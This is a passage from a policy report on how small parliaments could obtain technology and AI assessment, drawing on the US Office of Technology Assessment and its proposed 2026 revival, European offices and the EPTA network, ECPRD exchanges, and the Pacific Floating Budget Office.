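The Congressional Research Service answers questions from individual members and committees, usually much faster than a full assessment. In fiscal year 2019 it had 543 employees and GAO had 3,250, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. Only a small share of them worked on technology. Neither agency has a board of members of Congress with equal votes for each party, the arrangement that did most to make the Office of Technology Assessment acceptable to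 both parties.

The National Academy of Public Administration reviewed these arrangements for Congress in 2019. It recommended strengthening both agencies and creating a small office to help Congress recruit science advisers. It also found that committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015, which left fewer people able to use any report. The American Institute of Physics reported that congressional staff interviewed for the review wanted more personal advice from experts and a standing list of people to call. A small parliament could start such a list at almost no cost.

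Kohn writes that AI firms' lobbyists are circulating draft bills in Congress, while fellowship programs such as TechCongress place technologists in members' offices. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, has said that Congress must "dramatically increase" its basic knowledge to legislate on AI.

### The 2026 bill

On 29 October 2026 four Democrats and one Republican introduced a bill to bring the office back as the Congressional Office of Technology. In Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), the sponsors argue that Congress lacks independent expertise on AI, fusion energy and biotechnology. According to Will's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (2026), the bill, H.R. 10946, would require the office to answer questions within two weeks, allow scientists and engineers on leave from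 universities, companies or research groups to work there for up to a year, and require the office to coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplication.

The two-week deadline responds to the old complaint about late reports. It also leaves no time for three panel meetings and 100 reviewers, so the quick answers would have to rely on existing assessments or what the staff already knew. The year-long appointments would bring in people with recent experience of frontier AI, which changes too fast for a permanent staff of generalists to follow easily. But an engineer on leave from an AI company might be advising Congress on rules for a company that expects them back. The office would need to keep such people away from questions that affect their employers.

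The bill specifies no funding. According to Will, the most recent request for a revived office was $6 million, less than a fifth of the old office's final budget in 2019 dollars. The House approved that sum in 2019, but the final law left it out.

By 2 November, when Will reported on it, the bill had been introduced but had not advanced. Unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one. Earlier bills of this kind also failed to advance, and the R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* describes lingering doubts, particularly among conservatives, about the old office's model and its political baggage.

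### What a ten-member chamber could copy

In 1995 Congress spent about 40,000 dollars per member on the Office of Technology Assessment. At the same rate, a chamber of ten would have about 620,000 dollars a year at 2019 prices, which is not enough for one full assessment. With the same number of staff per member, it would have fewer than three employees. Finding 100 reviewers within Niue would mean asking one in 16 residents.

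The rules that made the office trustworthy cost much less than the research did, and most of them would work with very few people.

| Feature | In Washington | In a ten-member chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes for both sides | Six senators and six representatives | Two members, one from each side, who must agree |
| Joint requests | Committee chair and senior minority member | The same two members sign the question |
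| Distance from the work | Board stayed out of hiring and panels | Clerk chooses the analyst; members approve the question and see the draft |
| Options paper | 200 to 300 pages | Four pages, including the option of doing nothing |
| Panel of opponents | 12 to 20 people, three meetings | Four or five people, one meeting, some by video |
| Replies to critics | Memo to the board | One page attached to the paper |
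| Outside review | Up to 100 reviewers | Needs scale; two or three people abroad at most |
| Original research in many fields | More than 100 staff, plus contractors | Needs scale; reuse other institutions' work |

Equal votes are hard to arrange where one party holds every seat, as has happened in Barbados. The second vote could go to somebody outside the governing party whom the public trusts, such as the auditor general. The two members should also approve every paper that carries the parliament's name, however short. The missile-defence paper caused so much trouble partly because it lacked such approval.

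In a small chamber, an analyst can talk to all ten members in a week, find out what each has to vote on next, and report back before the vote. The Office of Technology Assessment lacked this advantage.

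## European parliamentary offices and their network

European parliaments began setting up assessment offices in the 1980s, modeled on the American one. France's office dates from 1983, Denmark's and the Netherlands' from 1986, and Britain's and Germany's from 1989, according to Hennen and Nierling's *A Cross-European comparative analysis of barriers and opportunities for establishing Technology Assessment* (2013). Most employ far fewer people than the American office did, and several have lasted longer. Denmark and the Belgian region of Flanders later gave theirs up.

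### Three forms

A European assessment office is usually a committee of members, a unit inside the parliament, or an independent institute outside it. The Institut für Technikfolgenabschätzung und Systemanalyse (2015), a German research institute, devoted an issue of its journal to these offices, comparing twelve of them by who steers, pays for and does the work.

OPECST, the French parliament's office for evaluating scientific and technological choices, is a committee of 18 deputies and 18 senators. The members write the reports themselves with help from staff, and the parliament pays for the work. In its 2024–25 session, OPECST discussed its members' draft report on the prospects of artificial intelligence. The draft was confidential until the committee adopted it. One member reminded colleagues that the office should aim for the broadest possible scientific consensus and leave party positions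 to the ordinary committees and the two chambers.

Members who have written a report understand it and can defend it in debate, but writing it takes a lot of their time. France can spare 36 of its roughly 925 parliamentarians. The same share of Niue's assembly would be less than one member, and Niue's members already have too many committee seats to fill.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology is a unit inside the parliament, which funds it. Its scientific staff work closely with members. Germany's office, known as TAB, falls between a parliamentary unit and an institute. Members of the Bundestag steer it and the parliament funds it, but its researchers work outside the parliament, and contractors do a considerable share of the research. According to EPTA, TAB's new projects include one on the potential and risks of AI agents and another on AI in the cultural and media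 industries.

The Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland have independent institutes. These institutes work for the government and the public as well as parliament, and no serving members of parliament sit on their boards. The Swiss centre recently published a brief on social scoring, in which a state awards its citizens points for their behaviour. Denmark's board was also an independent institute until 2012. In 2011 its state grant was 10.5 million kroner (about 1.4 million euros), or roughly a quarter of a euro per resident.

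An institute that is independent of the parliament can still rely on government funding, as the Dutch, Norwegian and Swiss institutes partly do. This may do little harm in a large country with a strong press. On a small island, a finance minister who wants to buy hospital software might also decide whether to fund the institute's only analyst for another year.

Catalonia has a cheaper arrangement. Its advisory board consists of nine members of parliament and nine scientists. Scientific institutions sponsor and carry out the work. The board has no fixed work programme and sets its priorities at its meetings. A small legislature could copy this arrangement with little money if it had enough independent scientists.

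### Luxembourg's Scientific Unit

Luxembourg is the best European case for a small legislature to study. It has nearly 700,000 people, and its single chamber of 60 deputies set up a Scientific Unit in September 2021. The unit has eight staff, according to the Chamber of Deputies' *Research for the parliament*, and calls on outside specialists at home and abroad as needed. EPTA's *Luxembourg* lists the staff's fields as law, economics, history and the social, natural and environmental sciences.

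Any deputy can ask the unit for research, as can committees, the Chamber's leadership, its secretary general, the political groups and the "sensibilités politiques" (groups with fewer than five deputies). This rule is more open than Washington's and would suit a parliament with a tiny opposition, because a lone deputy who suspects that a ministry has bought bad software can request research on it without a committee's permission. However, the staff can easily receive more requests than they can handle. If each deputy asked for one paper a year, each researcher would have to write seven or eight, before any requests from committees.

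When scientists disagree, the unit sets out the different viewpoints, the arguments for them and their consequences, according to the Chamber of Deputies' *Research at the service of the parliament*. The Chamber takes responsibility for the papers, so its presiding officers need to know what is about to be published.

Besides technology assessment, the unit provides legal expertise, writes about social and political questions and organises conferences. It is now running a large study of how well Luxembourg's democratic institutions would withstand an authoritarian drift. Combining these tasks makes sense in a small parliament, which could hardly keep eight people busy with technology alone. But urgent requests for legal opinions will probably take priority over longer studies, such as one on AI in hospitals. The Chamber also has a charter governing the use of AI in its own offices (Chambre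 des Députés, 2024).

The unit's cost can only be estimated. If each of its eight posts costs 120,000 euros a year, including overheads, the total is 960,000 euros, or 16,000 euros per deputy and about 1.40 euros per resident. At the same rate per resident, Barbados could afford three researchers and Niue would have about 2,300 euros a year. Luxembourg's example therefore shows what one of the larger small parliaments can do alone, while the smallest would have to share technology assessment with others.

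### Norway's board and the foresight bodies

Norway's board of technology is less closely tied to parliament. It involves experts and people with a stake in the subject throughout each project, which helps with legitimacy, and it addresses the public as well as members. Luxembourg's unit answers deputies' questions, so its work is more likely to be relevant to them. A small legislature with one analyst would probably do better to start with Luxembourg's approach and hold a public meeting when the subject calls for one.

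Some parliaments have instead chosen foresight, the study of long-term trends and possible futures. Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, has a Foresight Centre attached to its parliament. Finland's parliament has a Committee for the Future, which is in constant dialogue with the government and belongs to the EPTA network. Foresight can prepare members for questions such as which jobs AI may change over the next fifteen years, but it does not settle immediate decisions like whether to approve a particular contract.

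Foresight is also easier for governments to accept, because long-term scenarios rarely embarrass ministers. Hennen, Nierling and Mosoni-Fried (2016), in *Expanding the TA Landscape*, found that government agencies often used foresight for economic planning in countries where technology assessment was almost unknown. A parliament that sets up a foresight body to improve its scrutiny of AI should therefore check how much of the body's work concerns decisions the government is about to take.

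### What the EPTA network does

Most of these offices exchange work through EPTA, a lightly structured network founded in 1990. The members' directors meet each year, and a council of parliamentarians and advisory board members decides on cooperation and membership. The presidency changes each year, and its holder coordinates the network's activities and hosts the conference, the council and the directors' meeting. Members share the cost of meetings, joint projects, the website and the database.

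Each year EPTA publishes a report and holds a conference on one theme. The themes were generative AI in 2023, AI and democracy in 2024, the energy mix in 2025 and urban mobility in 2026. Members discussed urban mobility in Athens on 2 and 3 November (EPTA, 2026). EPTA's *Directors' Meeting in Thessaloniki 2026* (2026) reports that the directors chose the theme in April, after discussing their own use of AI tools. EPTA therefore does not choose its themes to fit any one parliament's needs. A committee that faced an AI bill in 2026 could use the two AI reports, but generative AI has changed a lot since the first came out (EPTA, 2023).

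Three or more members can start a joint project if other members can take part. The members' boards examine the proposal before the directors or the council decide on it, and only the participants are responsible for the result. Peissl and Barland's *Cross-European Technology Assessment* examined ten cross-border projects, three of them EPTA's own. It found that projects designed as original research, such as one on privacy from 2004 to 2006, tended to struggle. The offices had to pay for them from their own budgets and had no outside client, so other work took priority and the coordinators had to push harder.

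Country overviews worked better. Each office fills in a common template about policy in its own country, which is fairly quick, and the results inform the discussion at the annual conference. These overviews are the most useful product for a small legislature, because they show how a dozen or more countries have handled the same question. Peissl and Barland also warned that translating back and forth reduced accuracy, especially when members of the public took part, and that no office had international projects among its formal tasks. Some projects won European Union grants, but nobody funded the cooperation itself.

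EPTA's project database of members' reports and policy briefs is free for anyone to search. A clerk in Nauru could use it to find work on AI and cybersecurity. Reports from German, Swiss or Dutch offices may not be available in English, but the clerk can get a rough translation from an AI model and ask the office that wrote the report about any important passages.

EPTA does not answer requests from parliaments that have no office. It has no research staff of its own, and its members work for their own parliaments. If the clerk of Nauru's parliament wrote to ask whether a particular AI system was safe for the island's hospital, nobody in the network would be responsible for replying. The director of a member office might point the clerk to a relevant report as a favour.

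### Who can join

EPTA has six criteria for full membership, and its council can admit an office that falls short on three of them as an associate. Associates take part in all activities but have no vote in the council. Offices that just want to follow the work need only the current presidency's consent to become observers.

| Criterion for full members | Can associates fall short? | Effect on a small legislature |
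|---|---|---|
| Operates in Europe, as the Council of Europe defines it | Yes | Pacific and Caribbean offices can apply as associates |
| Devotes itself to technology assessment or related work | No | A library or legal service would need to add a programme of assessment |
| Serves the parliament | No | A government science adviser would not qualify |
| Has its own budget and secretariat | Yes | An analyst in the clerk's office could qualify |
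| Is competent in scientific and technological issues | Yes | A generalist team could qualify |
| Applies in writing | No | One letter |

An associate must also have a programme of technology assessment and the resources to carry it out, so a parliament without a programme cannot join to get one from others. The criteria still leave room for unusual bodies. The associates on EPTA's older list include the research services of the Chilean, Japanese and Mexican parliaments and a university research centre in Liège.

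EPTA's membership criteria do not settle how to count a unit shared by several parliaments. Nentwich (2016), in *The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA) Network*, gave the limit as one member per country, so the council would have to decide whether a shared unit counts once or takes the place of every country it serves. Observer status would avoid the problem while the unit was new.

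EPTA's home page gives its membership as 23, but its current member list has 14 full members and 10 associates. European parliaments have been slow to create offices. In 2015 EPTA had 14 full members and three associates, and all the growth since then has come from associates, several of them outside Europe. The number of full members has not grown, although Luxembourg has joined.

Luxembourg joined the network in October 2022, barely a year after the Chamber created its unit, and took over the presidency for 2027 at the Athens meeting. The unit's eight researchers will have to host three meetings and coordinate the network on top of their work for deputies. This is a good time for other small legislatures to get in touch, because the 2027 presidency is held by a parliament close to their own size and the directors will choose the theme in the spring if they follow this year's timetable.

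### Seven attempts to start an office

From 2011 to 2015, the European Union funded PACITA (Parliaments and Civil Society in Technology Assessment), a project to spread technology assessment. Part of it looked at Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Ireland, Lithuania, Portugal and Wallonia, the French-speaking region of Belgium, none of which had an assessment office.

A local team studied each country with help from an experienced office. For example, Norway's board helped the team in Ireland, and Denmark's board helped the team in Hungary. From February 2012 to March 2013, the teams read policy documents and held about ten 60- to 90-minute interviews per country with people from government, parliament, industry, science, the media and civil society groups. They also ran two workshops in each country. Hennen and Nierling explain that the workshops were meant to raise interest in technology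 assessment as well as to gather information.

The local teams chose whom to interview and wanted the idea to succeed, so the interest that politicians expressed is weak evidence. The obstacles the teams found are more believable, because the teams would rather not have found them.

In the seven countries and regions studied, parliaments had little say in science policy. Their science committees dealt mainly with universities and held only occasional hearings, while expert councils advised the government. Governments wanted research to produce economic growth and had little interest in a technology assessment body that might raise doubts. There was little public debate about technology in most of the seven, though Ireland and Wallonia had somewhat more. In Hungary, each government had reorganised the science advice system at least once in its four-year term. Czech and Hungarian interviewees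 also reported a lack of money and trained people.

Some interviewees blamed members' lack of scientific training. Hennen and colleagues doubted this and suspected that members saw no reason to examine the risks of new technology when everyone agreed that research led to prosperity. If they are right, a parliament will not create demand for assessments by sending members on science courses. A controversy over a particular system, such as a benefits program that wrongly cuts people off, would probably create more demand.

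The teams in Ireland, Portugal and Wallonia recommended an office to support the parliament. Those in Bulgaria and Lithuania preferred a network of existing institutions coordinated by one of them, and a Lithuanian group began writing policy briefs to demonstrate the work. In the Czech Republic and Hungary, where the academies of sciences had the most influence, the teams favored working through them and were pessimistic about an office.

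Wallonia came closest to creating an office, after several earlier attempts. In 1994 a minister proposed giving the task to an advisory council on science policy. The council completed four studies but gave up in 2002, having never received a request from the parliament or the government. A member of the Walloon parliament proposed a new institute in 2008, and two ministers jointly announced one in 2011. They spent about two years arguing over whether it should serve Wallonia alone or also the French Community, a Belgian authority that also covers French speakers in Brussels. Researchers from Liège continued to promote the idea at working lunches, where members of parliament tried out assessments on subjects such as cloud computing. A decree reached the committees, but the parliament dissolved in spring 2014 before they could pass it.

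The ministers disagreed about whom the institute would serve, not about technology assessment itself. A unit shared by several islands would face the same question from the start, and it would be wise to settle it before announcing anything.

More than a decade after PACITA, Wallonia, Portugal and Lithuania have associate members in EPTA but no full members, and the other four are not on EPTA's membership list. PACITA may have helped the three, but the Walloon campaign and a Portuguese debate had begun before it. Lithuania, the least populous of the seven, had more than three million people at the time. For a parliament serving a tenth as many people, the record suggests that persuading colleagues could take years. According to the German institute's journal issue, national debates about creating an office had often lasted longer than a decade.

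### How Flanders and Denmark gave up their offices

Two of the experienced offices that advised PACITA's local teams lost their public funding while the study was under way. One was the institute that Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, had founded in July 2000. Its board had eight members of the Flemish parliament, from different parties, and eight experts. Its staff consisted of a director, a communications manager and four to six researchers. They produced reports and organised hearings, citizen panels, plays and technology festivals.

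In November 2010 the parliament's leadership set up a working group of party representatives to consider the future of three bodies attached to the parliament. The Green representative walked out in May 2011, complaining that the group was prejudiced and had settled on closure too quickly. According to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, the leadership decided on 24 October to end the institute's work by 31 December 2012. The leadership argued that a parliament should not pay for research that others could do better.

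The plan was to give up the research but keep advising the Flemish parliament through a committee of members and scientists, like Catalonia's. But the parliament dropped the idea within months. In July 2012 the Flemish government moved the research and much of the budget to VITO, a technology research organisation that works for customers, so the parliament lost both the advice and the research. The institute's director, Robby Berloznik, told an interviewer that "independence also means that nobody will defend you when you are in trouble".

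Denmark's board had been one of the best-known in the world, largely because of its consensus conferences, at which ordinary citizens question experts and write recommendations. On 15 November 2011 every party in the Danish parliament agreed to raise the national research reserve by 300 million kroner. Ending the board's grant helped pay for the increase, according to the bill to abolish the board, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012). This saved about 10 million kroner a year, a thirtieth of the increase. Three days after the agreement, the chairs and directors of the other European offices protested in an open letter to Danish members that praised the board's leading role (EPTA, 2011), but the grant was still ended.

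The minister, Morten Østergaard, told the parliament that abolishing the board was a necessary change of priorities (Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser, *Svar på L 79*, 2012). Nobody in the government accused the board of bad work. The committee that examined the bill praised the board's independence and originality but recommended passing the bill unchanged (Folketinget, *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet*, 2012).

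In June 2012 the board became a private non-profit foundation that had to compete for its projects. The minister ruled out a fixed state grant because it would have defeated the purpose of the cut, Østergaard explained in *L 79, endeligt svar på spørgsmål 3*. The foundation expected to turn over about 9 million kroner a year and wrote rules to keep its projects independent of the clients who paid for them. EPTA listed the old board as a full member and later the foundation as an associate.

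The two official reasons contradict each other. Flemish politicians closed their institute because it did research, which they thought a parliament should not fund. The Danish ministry wanted to spend its money on research and did not count the board's work as research. Technology assessment lies between research and advice, so anyone looking for savings can argue that someone else should fund it.

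Having members of parliament on the board did not protect an office either. They made up half of the Flemish board and were barred by law from the Danish one, yet the two offices closed within a year of each other. Party hostility may have played some part in Flanders, where the Greens and socialists had been the keenest supporters of technology assessment, but it cannot explain the closure in Denmark, where every party signed the agreement.

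Falling demand fits Denmark better. In EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, the foundation says that politics had hardened into two blocs over the previous ten years, which left less room for dialogue and less interest in independent assessments. Parliamentary committees had asked for far fewer hearings in the last five years. Many Danes had apparently never heard of the board, despite its fame abroad. An office that wants to survive could therefore track requests from members as closely as its budget. If requests fall over several years, it has time to ask committee chairs what they need.

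### Parliaments that answer one another's questions

Parliaments without an assessment office can still use the European Centre for Parliamentary Research and Documentation (ECPRD), which the Speakers of Europe's parliamentary assemblies requested in 1977. ECPRD describes itself as more a network of people than a centre. When one parliament sends a question, officials in the others reply by describing what their own country does. The European Parliament and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe support the exchange.

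Members use the network heavily. According to ECPRD (2021), it handled 325 requests in 2020, up from 306 the year before, and received 8,517 replies to them. In 2023 and 2024 together there were 676 requests and 19,197 replies, or about 28 replies per request. ECPRD reports that AI has become one of the main new subjects since January 2023. Member parliaments also normally host four to six seminars a year.

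ECPRD suits the rule questions described in an earlier section. Suppose Malta's parliament is considering a ban on deepfakes of candidates. One message could bring more than two dozen replies on whether other countries have such a ban, how they define a deepfake and whether anyone has been prosecuted. Researching this from Valletta would take one person weeks. Respondents would describe the law but rarely judge whether it worked, so someone in Malta would still have to compare the replies and ask about the cases that failed.

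The exchange also depends on members answering requests as well as making them. There are about 340 requests a year, so a parliament that answered every one would send more than one reply each working day. A secretariat the size of Liechtenstein's could not do that and would have to choose the subjects on which its experience is useful to others. The network adopted new guidelines for requests and replies in 2021, according to ECPRD.

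ECPRD membership is open to parliaments whose Speakers belong to the European Conference of Presidents of Parliament. This includes Europe's smallest states but excludes Kiribati and Barbados. According to ECPRD's *Disclaimer*, replies do not necessarily represent the official position of the parliament that sends them, and nobody may pass them outside the network without their authors' consent. A committee that wants to publish its evidence should ask for that consent in the original request, because it is unlikely to get consent from 28 authors in the week before a vote.

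## Lending staff and pooling services between small parliaments

Parliaments exchange answers through ECPRD, but each parliament still has to find someone to write them. Several Pacific parliaments also lend each other staff. Through the Pacific Floating Budget Office, researchers from different parliaments spend a week or two, in person or online, analysing one country's budget and briefing its members of parliament before they vote. Their own parliaments continue to employ the researchers during this work. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) arranges the missions from its office in Fiji, and foreign governments pay for them.

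The missions deal with budgets, not AI, but they are worth studying closely because they are probably the nearest thing small parliaments have to a regular shared analytical service. Anyone pooling work on AI will face the same problems of trust, timing and money.

### A budget mission, step by step

In February 2019 no Pacific parliament had a budget office, and some had no research unit, according to UNDP's *The Pacific Floating Budget Office* (2019). Members often voted on the budget without any independent analysis of it. *Pacific Parliamentary Effectiveness Initiative* (Annawitt 2024), an evaluation that UNDP commissioned, describes how the remedy began in 2016, when foreign researchers helped Fiji's parliament write its first budget briefs. By 2018 Fiji's own library and research staff could help Solomon Islands do the same.

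A mission starts when a parliament asks for one. UNDP assembles the visitors, but a team leader from the host parliament directs them, according to UNDP's *Empowering Pacific Parliaments through Floating Budget Office* (2024). This arrangement probably makes the work much more legitimate, since a government can hardly complain that foreigners chose what to examine.

The first mission to Solomon Islands, in March 2018, had seven visitors from the parliaments of Fiji, Tonga, New Zealand, Australia and New South Wales. Each worked with a local researcher on the draft budgets of particular ministries. The pairs wrote a short note on each budget and contributed to an overview called "2018 Budget at a glance". The notes went to all members and especially to the public accounts committee, as UNDP's *“Floating Budget Analysis” to boost Parliaments’ capacity to review budget* (2018) describes. Derek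 Sikua, a member of that committee, found them simple and quite easy to follow.

Pairing a visiting expert with a local researcher gives the expert a colleague who knows what each ministry is likely to hide, and it gives the researcher practice. An expert working alone would also finish the notes, but the local staff would not learn how to write them.

The briefs originally covered one ministry at a time, but later teams also wrote about subjects that cut across ministries, such as climate change and the budget's effects on women and men. In Fiji, this showed a pattern that a ministry-by-ministry reading would have missed. The government cut its climate budget by 28% in 2020/21, yet climate spending rose from 9.3% to 10.1% of operating receipts, according to Novović (2021), in *Final Evaluation of the Project Strengthening Pacific Public Finance Management and Governance*. Members needed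 both figures because the cut alone might have led them to accuse the government of abandoning its climate policy, and the share alone would not have shown that there was much less money.

The table shows how the teams have varied.

| Mission | Date | Parliaments that lent staff | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomon Islands | March 2018 | Fiji, Tonga, New Zealand, Australia, New South Wales | UNDP |
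| Samoa | May 2019 | Fiji, Papua New Guinea, Vanuatu, Tonga, Australia | UNDP |
| Vanuatu (supplementary budget) | June 2019 | Samoa, Australia, New Zealand | UNDP |
| Tonga (online) | May 2020 | Fiji, New Zealand | Scoop |
| Fiji | July 2022 | Victoria, Australia, Tonga | Parliament of Victoria |
| Tonga | 2025 | Fiji, New Zealand, Solomon Islands, Vanuatu | Legislative Assembly of Tonga |
| Vanuatu | October 2025 | Tonga, Solomon Islands, New Zealand, Queensland, Kiribati, Fiji | Parliament of Vanuatu |
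| Solomon Islands | November 2025 | Tonga, Vanuatu, Fiji, Kiribati, New South Wales | Gagahe |

The host countries in the table range in population from about 100,000 (Tonga) to 900,000 (Fiji). The team has also worked in Papua New Guinea, which is far larger. Niue, Nauru and Tuvalu need outside analysts more than any of these countries, but they are not among the hosts. Their parliaments have few or no researchers to pair with a visitor, and none to lend in return.

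### Getting the briefs out before the vote

Whether a brief is useful depends on the timetable. Samoa allowed plenty of time in 2019, when the government presented its budget on 28 May and the debate began on 18 June, according to UNDP's *Legislative Assembly of Samoa to receive Independent Analysis* (2019). In Vanuatu that June, members were briefed on a Wednesday and debated the supplementary budget the following week. UNDP's *Supplementary Budget Analysis Benefits Vanuatu Members of Parliament* (2019) quotes a government backbencher and an opposition member who both found the briefing useful. Tonga's members also got their briefing a week before the debate in 2025, according to the Legislative Assembly of Tonga's *MPs Briefed Ahead of 2025/26 Budget Discussions* (2025).

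Other parliaments have much less time. Approval often takes only three to seven days, and researchers may first see the documents on the day the government presents them, according to *Transforming Parliamentary Budget Oversight throughout the Pacific*, a page by the consultant who designed the office's analysis software.

In 2021 UNDP paid for this software, an Excel workbook that automates the repetitive parts of the analysis. Researchers had done that work by hand, with several rounds of checking to catch errors. The consultant says the tool cut days of work to hours and that Pacific parliaments were still using it four years later. The page advertises the consultant's services, so the time saved may be a best case. Excel was still a sensible choice, since the staff already knew it and could keep using the workbook after the consultant left.

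Preparation helps as much as software. Yasivou Kalaniuvalu of Tonga's parliament, who has been on several missions, told UNDP that researchers should read the country's earlier briefs and budget documents before they join the team.

Different financial years make the arrangement possible. Vanuatu's year starts in January, Tonga's in July and Fiji's in August, so researchers can help elsewhere while their own parliament is quiet. The OECD's *Pacific Floating Parliament Budget Office*, an entry on the organisation's public innovation website, says the scheme could not work between countries with the same timetable. That is a serious warning for work on AI, which follows no yearly timetable. If a new model or a wave of cyberattacks raises the same question in six countries in one month, all six parliaments will want their researchers at home. But they will also want much the same analysis, which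 one team could write once.

The team learned during the pandemic that it did not always have to travel. Researchers in Fiji and New Zealand supported Tonga online in May 2020, the first time the office had worked that way, according to Scoop's *Pacific Parliaments Overcome Physical Barriers To Support Budget Analysis In Tonga* (2020). By April 2021 there had been online missions to Vanuatu and Solomon Islands, and another to Tonga. The Solomon Islands mission of 3–18 November 2025 combined the two methods, with each parliament providing one person in the room and one online, according to Gagahe's *NPSI hosts Pacific budget researchers ahead of PAC inquiry into 2026 Budget* (2025). Its sessions covered drafting, fact-checking and proofreading, and its findings went straight to the public accounts committee's inquiry into the 2026 budget.

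Building trust took longer than building the software. Powerful politicians dislike outsiders examining their accounts, and according to the OECD entry, it took a long time before a foreign team could work on something so sensitive. The entry recommends working with both government and opposition. Opposition members were especially pleased because they now had the same expert help as the government's side.

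The teams also brief community groups, and in 2024 Tonga and Fiji each held a one-day workshop for them. At the Fiji workshop, Ana Vesikula of the women's organisation Soqosoqo Vakamarama iTaukei asked for the budget in the country's three main languages. Even an accurate, timely brief can leave out many of the people it concerns if it is only in English.

### What lending costs

Donors cover most of the visible costs. Three projects, one each from the European Union, New Zealand and Japan, paid for the 2019 Vanuatu mission. New Zealand and Japan were still paying in October 2025, when the Parliament of Vanuatu thanked them in *Ensuring Efficiency and Transparency* (2025).

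The Legislative Assembly of Tonga (2025) announced a ten-day visit by nine researchers and a consultant. If flights cost 2,500 dollars a person, and food and lodging the same again, the visit would cost about 50,000 dollars, not counting salaries or the consultant's fee. The visitors would provide about 100 days of work, a little under half of what one full-time analyst does in a year, but they would provide it in the only two weeks when the parliament badly needs ten analysts.

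The staff time that lending parliaments give up is easy to overlook. Suppose six parliaments each hosted a ten-day mission every year and sent one person to each of the other five. Every parliament would lose 50 working days, or almost a quarter of a researcher's year. Fiji might manage that, but Kiribati, where one secretary does all the work of a committee, would struggle. Working online would save the fares but take just as many days, and staff who don't travel are easier to interrupt.

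Larger parliaments can therefore end up giving more than they get. Australia and New Zealand can accept this while they regard the staff loans as aid, and their staff do learn something. Igor Donsen, a committee manager from Victoria who worked on a climate brief, told UNDP that much of what he had learned would be useful at home. If only small parliaments took part, the rules of their shared unit would have to settle what each one owes the others.

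### Two evaluations, and what they say about the office

Annawitt's ratings in the main evaluation cover the whole second phase of the Pacific Parliamentary Effectiveness Initiative, in which the Floating Budget Office was one of many activities. New Zealand funded the phase with 5.4 million dollars, and UNDP ran it from April 2019 to December 2023. UNDP also used the money to train new members, help parliaments rewrite their rules of procedure, buy video-conferencing equipment and encourage women into politics.

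Annawitt rated this whole initiative 3 out of 4, or satisfactory, for effectiveness. It did best at reforming procedure and helping parliaments meet online, and worst at getting political parties to put forward more women. It received 2 for relevance and coherence. Its efficiency rating is 3 in the summary but 2 in the body of the report, where Annawitt blames an overstretched team for much of the weak management.

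The initiative received a low mark for relevance partly because the parliaments it was meant for had no formal role in running it. UNDP held planning meetings with them in 2019 and 2020, but stopped during the pandemic and did not resume them. Several parliaments told Annawitt that they wanted to understand the initiative's aims better. They tended to ask for whatever they needed that month, as one would expect when they had no say in the plan.

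Annawitt proposed a board on which the donor, UNDP and the four parliaments that received most support (Vanuatu, Tonga, the Cook Islands and Solomon Islands) would decide by consensus. Other parliaments might get the minutes. A board of six can decide more easily than a board of twelve, but this one would still leave Niue, Nauru and Tuvalu without a seat. Perhaps the three could take turns filling one.

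Donor dependence was the main threat to whatever the initiative had achieved. In Solomon Islands, a separate UNDP project had paid for the finance ministry to hold budget hearings with community groups. The hearings stopped when the project ended because the government said it could not afford them.

These findings rest on thin evidence. UNDP could not supply the work plans, most of the spending reports or any monitoring data, and staff said some files had disappeared during a change of computer system. UNDP's Pacific office cancelled the evaluator's field visit for political reasons. Annawitt instead interviewed 33 people remotely, mostly clerks, parliamentary staff, advisers and aid officials. Interviews with government and opposition leaders could not be arranged, and only a few serving members took part. The rating of 3 is therefore an experienced evaluator's judgement, based largely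 on the views of people who had received free help and wanted more.

Annawitt's evaluation calls the Floating Budget Office an "ingenious solution to a resource problem". Every participating parliament was satisfied with it, and Annawitt suggests that parliaments pool other services in the same way. But researchers who had been on missions questioned how visitors and Pacific staff shared the analysis, whether the scheme could last and whether it was worth the money. UNDP's consultants and staff from Australian parliaments still had to check the quality of the briefs. Annawitt recommends a separate evaluation of the office, after which UNDP might gradually hand it over to the parliaments.

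Tonga may be closest to taking over the analysis from outside researchers. Ilaisaane Vaihu, secretary of its public accounts committee, was pleased that local staff could now do the work when those researchers are unavailable, according to the Legislative Assembly of Tonga's *UNDP Floating Budget Office Virtual Workshop Concludes*. The real test will be a year without visitors, and Tonga had them in both 2024 and 2025.

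Novović's evaluation, completed in 2021, covered the EU's contribution, a project of about 2.8 million euros that also supported auditors and community groups. Novović concluded that the office had made members better able to examine budgets. However, the project measured its success mostly by counting outputs, such as budget analyses. The survey meant to show whether parliaments had improved was not ready when the evaluation ended.

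The best evidence that anyone used the briefs comes from Solomon Islands. In 2022, briefings for community groups were based on the team's analysis. The groups' national network then made a submission to the public accounts committee, which adopted many of its recommendations in a report to the government. Annawitt's account relies partly on an interview with the network's head and does not show whether the government changed the budget. The evidence from Tonga is even weaker. In the Legislative Assembly of Tonga's *UNDP Virtual Floating Budget Office Workshop Commences with Pacific Island Parliaments*, Vaihu reported "overwhelmingly positive" feedback and more engaged members.

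Annawitt says the OECD has recognised the office as innovative and cost-effective, but the OECD's entry reads like a description by the office's own promoters and contains no measurements.

### Shared auditors and a shared regulator

Small government audit offices in the region also pool staff. Auditors from Kiribati, Nauru and Tuvalu have worked in joint teams on one another's government accounts under the subregional support programme of the Pacific Association of Supreme Audit Institutions. This is very close to what the budget researchers do, except that auditors have a legal duty to finish the work each year even if no visiting colleague comes.

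The EU project shows that people who are good at technical work may not be good at running a grant. UNDP put the association in charge of the project's audit work, although an assessment in October 2018 had found weaknesses in its controls, including how it bought goods and services. The association was late to adopt a new purchasing policy, key staff left in the first year, and work fell behind. In June 2020 UNDP took over management and left the association to give technical support and check quality. Novović found that progress then improved.

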